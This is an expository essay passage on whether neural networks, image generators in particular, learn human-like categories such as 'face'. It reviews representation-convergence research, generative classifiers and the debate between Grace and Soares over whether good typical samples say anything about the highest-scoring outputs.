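In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed more broadly that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they likened to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They compared whole layers by measuring which images or captions each network represents as similar. These similarities matched more closely between larger vision and language models, even though one kind had learned from pictures and the other from text.

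Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of this apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Some common measures give unrelated networks a positive score, and the score rises with the number of units per layer. Many studies also compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 24-layer networks have 576, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

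To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images so that each image in one network was compared with an unrelated one in the other. They repeated this many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled comparisons produced. Agreement about the overall arrangement of the data then largely disappeared. Networks still agreed about which items were each other's nearest neighbours, though not about the distances between them. Chance has little effect on this measure. If each of 1,001 items has 10 neighbours, two unrelated networks should share only

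10 / (1,001 − 1) = 1%

of them.

Other critics have narrowed the claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that better models are more alike only by the nearest-neighbour measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it tests neighbour relations and distances separately at both scales. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge on the events that Huh and colleagues describe as underlying the data, because those events are not themselves representations. Landau and Keren make the related point that even if two networks organise images in the same way, that doesn't settle what either represents.

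Two networks can also rank an image's neighbours in the same order and still have different categories. Suppose one network places a portrait at a distance of 1 from another portrait, 2 from a socket that looks like a face and 3 from a teapot, while a second network places it at distances of 1, 8 and 9. If everything within 2.5 of the portrait counted as a face, only the first network's category would include the socket. These comparisons don't include people, so even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show that they had the human category.

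### Whether generators make human mistakes

A direct comparison with people needs a generator that can classify images. A text-to-image diffusion model can do this without further training, as *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) and other work from the same year showed. A program adds noise to a picture and runs the denoiser once with a prompt for each possible category, such as "dog" and "clock". It then chooses the category c with the smallest average error,

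E[w(t) × ‖x − x̂(c, t)‖²],

where x is the original picture, x̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it, t is the noise level and w(t) sets how much each noise level counts.

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos compared such classifiers with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. Some images had the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a dog covered in clock faces. Shape bias is the share of answers matching the shape, among those that matched either the shape or the texture, and people averaged 96%.

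The researchers also measured whether classifiers and people made mistakes on the same images. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images by chance. If they actually do so on 88%, their error consistency is

(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they always fail on the same images.

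| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (diffusion model) | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti (generator that isn't a diffusion model) | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per category | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per category | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B (large recognition network) | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
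| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Imagen's mistakes were the most human-like of any model tested, but people still agreed with each other much more than with Imagen. The generators were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects. Stable Diffusion's mistakes were no more human-like than those of CLIP with one prompt, and its text encoder comes from CLIP, so some of its similarity to people may have come from language.

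The last two rows help explain the shape bias. Noise hides fine texture more than it hides overall shape. When Jaini and colleagues trained and tested an ordinary recognition network on images with the kind of noise used in diffusion training, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. But the network became less accurate, and its mistakes became less like people's. A strong shape bias alone therefore doesn't show that a network has human categories.

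In one test, researchers gave generators a picture of a rock in which people see a face, along with a prompt asking for a face. The generators drew one in the place and pose that people see. This suggests that generators can use the same rough cues as people, but the prompt had already asked for a face. A more informative test would run the classifier on many such rocks and on ordinary ones, and check whether its "face" scores rise and fall with people's.

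### Which faces look alike

People also judge some pairs of faces to be more alike than others, and a network with a human-like representation should show the same pattern. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) tested six networks with the same basic design but different training. Two learned to identify people and two were autoencoders. One network in each pair was trained on photographs and the other on computer-generated heads. The fifth learned to recover the settings used to generate a head, such as its shape, pose and lighting, and the sixth learned to recognise ordinary objects.

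The 864 participants arranged sets of six pairs of faces from most to least alike. Guo and colleagues compared each participant's order with each network's using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and 0.94 if they differ only by a swap of two neighbouring pairs. For randomly chosen frontal faces made with the computer-generated heads, all six networks predicted people's judgements about equally well.

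The researchers then created pairs of faces to make the networks disagree as much as possible, and clear differences appeared. The tree units pose a similar problem because two explanations can fit ordinary pictures equally well and differ only on carefully chosen ones.

Three networks predicted people's judgements best across all the experiments: the one that recovered the settings, the one that identified people in photographs and the one that recognised objects. The differences between them were not statistically significant. No network predicted the judgements as well as their consistency would allow.

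The autoencoders are the closest of the six to image generators, because they learned by reproducing pictures. The one trained on photographs was among the best on computer-generated heads in different poses, but neither of the two did well overall. Guo and colleagues suggested that having to reproduce every pixel makes autoencoders retain details that matter little to how alike two faces look. This is some evidence that learning to produce pictures of faces isn't enough to make a network represent their differences as people do. The finding may not extend to GANs or diffusion models, which the study didn't test. StyleGAN3 supplied some of the pictures, but the researchers didn't compare its activations with people's judgements. The study also concerned differences between faces rather than the category itself, and the object-recognition network's success shows that a network can predict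 these differences fairly well without learning "face" as a labelled category.

### The missing nose

The best-known argument that networks learn the human category comes from a debate about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component could ruin the result. For example, a future without a value for boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet networks that learn from many photographs of faces don't leave out the nose. Grace thought a child drawing from memory might leave one out, and that people who try to write down human values make the same kind of mistake. A network that learns values from examples might avoid it.

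As evidence, Grace showed eight unselected faces from a website that displays StyleGAN portraits, and said that almost none of the faces on the site were obviously malformed, though one had been neon green goo.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, was not persuaded. Soares wanted to see the image that a network would rate as most face-like, and said it wouldn't look very human. Several people objected that this misunderstood how image generators work. A GAN or diffusion model turns random noise into a typical image from the range it has learned, and doesn't search for the most face-like one. One of them tried what seemed the nearest equivalent, setting all of a StyleGAN's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary face.

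Others answered that maximisation matters because a system that pursues a goal compares possible actions and chooses the one with the highest score, so the score must still be accurate for the highest-scoring actions. Someone who wants to write an excellent essay needs to be able to tell which essays are excellent, and being able to produce typical ones isn't enough. Some also said that Grace had answered the wrong question, because they had always expected an advanced AI to learn what people value and doubted only that it would act on those values.

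### Drawing, scoring and searching

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three abilities as one. A network can draw typical faces without being able to score how face-like an arbitrary image is. Its scores can also be accurate for ordinary images but wrong for images found by searching for the highest score.

If eight random generated faces all have noses, networks clearly don't leave out the nose as a rule, which was Grace's main point. But eight faces are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if the true failure rate were 31%, there would be about a 5% chance of eight good faces in a row. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would require checking about 30,000 faces and finding no failures. Other generators do make mistakes of this general kind, such as the three-legged trousers that Kamb and Ganguli reported. A critic of Grace's argument added that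 rare failures hardly matter for pictures, because people can see a bad face and discard it, but that one failure could be disastrous in a system that makes important decisions. People can also judge a picture of a face almost perfectly, but they can't judge the long-term effects of an action nearly as well.

Typical faces also reveal little about the limits of the category. A network could draw perfect portraits and still treat a mask differently than people do.

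The evidence that these networks can score how face-like an image is is less encouraging. Glow could generate faces but assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to faces. Text-to-image models did much better as classifiers in Jaini and colleagues' experiments, but those tests supplied prompts and a short list of categories. Some participants in the debate proposed using a GAN's discriminator for scoring. However, a discriminator trained only on portraits learns to distinguish real portraits from generated ones, not faces from other things.

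Searching for the highest score is harder still, because the search favours errors. Suppose a network's score for an image x is

s(x) = f(x) + e(x),

where f is how face-like people would find the image and e is the network's error. A real face has an f of 1, and for nearly all images e is between −0.1 and 0.1. The score is then very reliable on ordinary photographs. But if a single meaningless pattern has an f of 0 and an e of 2, a search for the highest score will choose it over every face. Random sampling would almost never come across that pattern, which is why good samples provide so little reassurance about the maximum.

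Le and colleagues came close to running Soares's test in 2012. They computed the image that most strongly activated their face unit, and it looked like a face. But this tested one unit in an encoder rather than a generator's whole category. Adversarial examples suggest that a network's category can differ from the human one, because a search can also find images that a recognition network misclassifies.

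The zero-input experiment isn't a test of this kind, because the most probable input needn't produce the most face-like image. The bell-shaped distribution is densest at zero, but a typical input, a list of 512 random numbers, is about √512, or 23, units from zero. The experiment shows that the generator can handle an unusual input, and that the input at the centre of the distribution produces an ordinary face.

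Sampling and maximising also overlap somewhat in practice. Many text-to-image systems exaggerate the effect of the prompt, which pushes each picture further towards the category than plain sampling would. One participant in the debate said that diffusion models used for planning behave similarly, with stronger pressure towards a high score producing plans that score better but are less realistic.

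Researchers could run the test that Soares asked for on a generator trained on varied scenes. They would train a probe for faces on one of its layers, search for the random input that gives the highest probe score, and ask people whether the resulting picture shows a face. In a second search, they would change the layer's activations directly, which allows states that no input would produce. If the first search found faces and the second found strange patterns, a high probe score would indicate a face only for activations that an input can produce.

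If a network's picture of a face looked strange, it would still have to be compared with a human equivalent to tell whether the two categories differ. Nobody in the debate knew what image would most strongly activate a person's face-detecting brain cells, and one participant expected it to look grotesque too. Cartoonists exaggerate eyes and mouths well beyond those of any real face, and people still easily see the result as a face.
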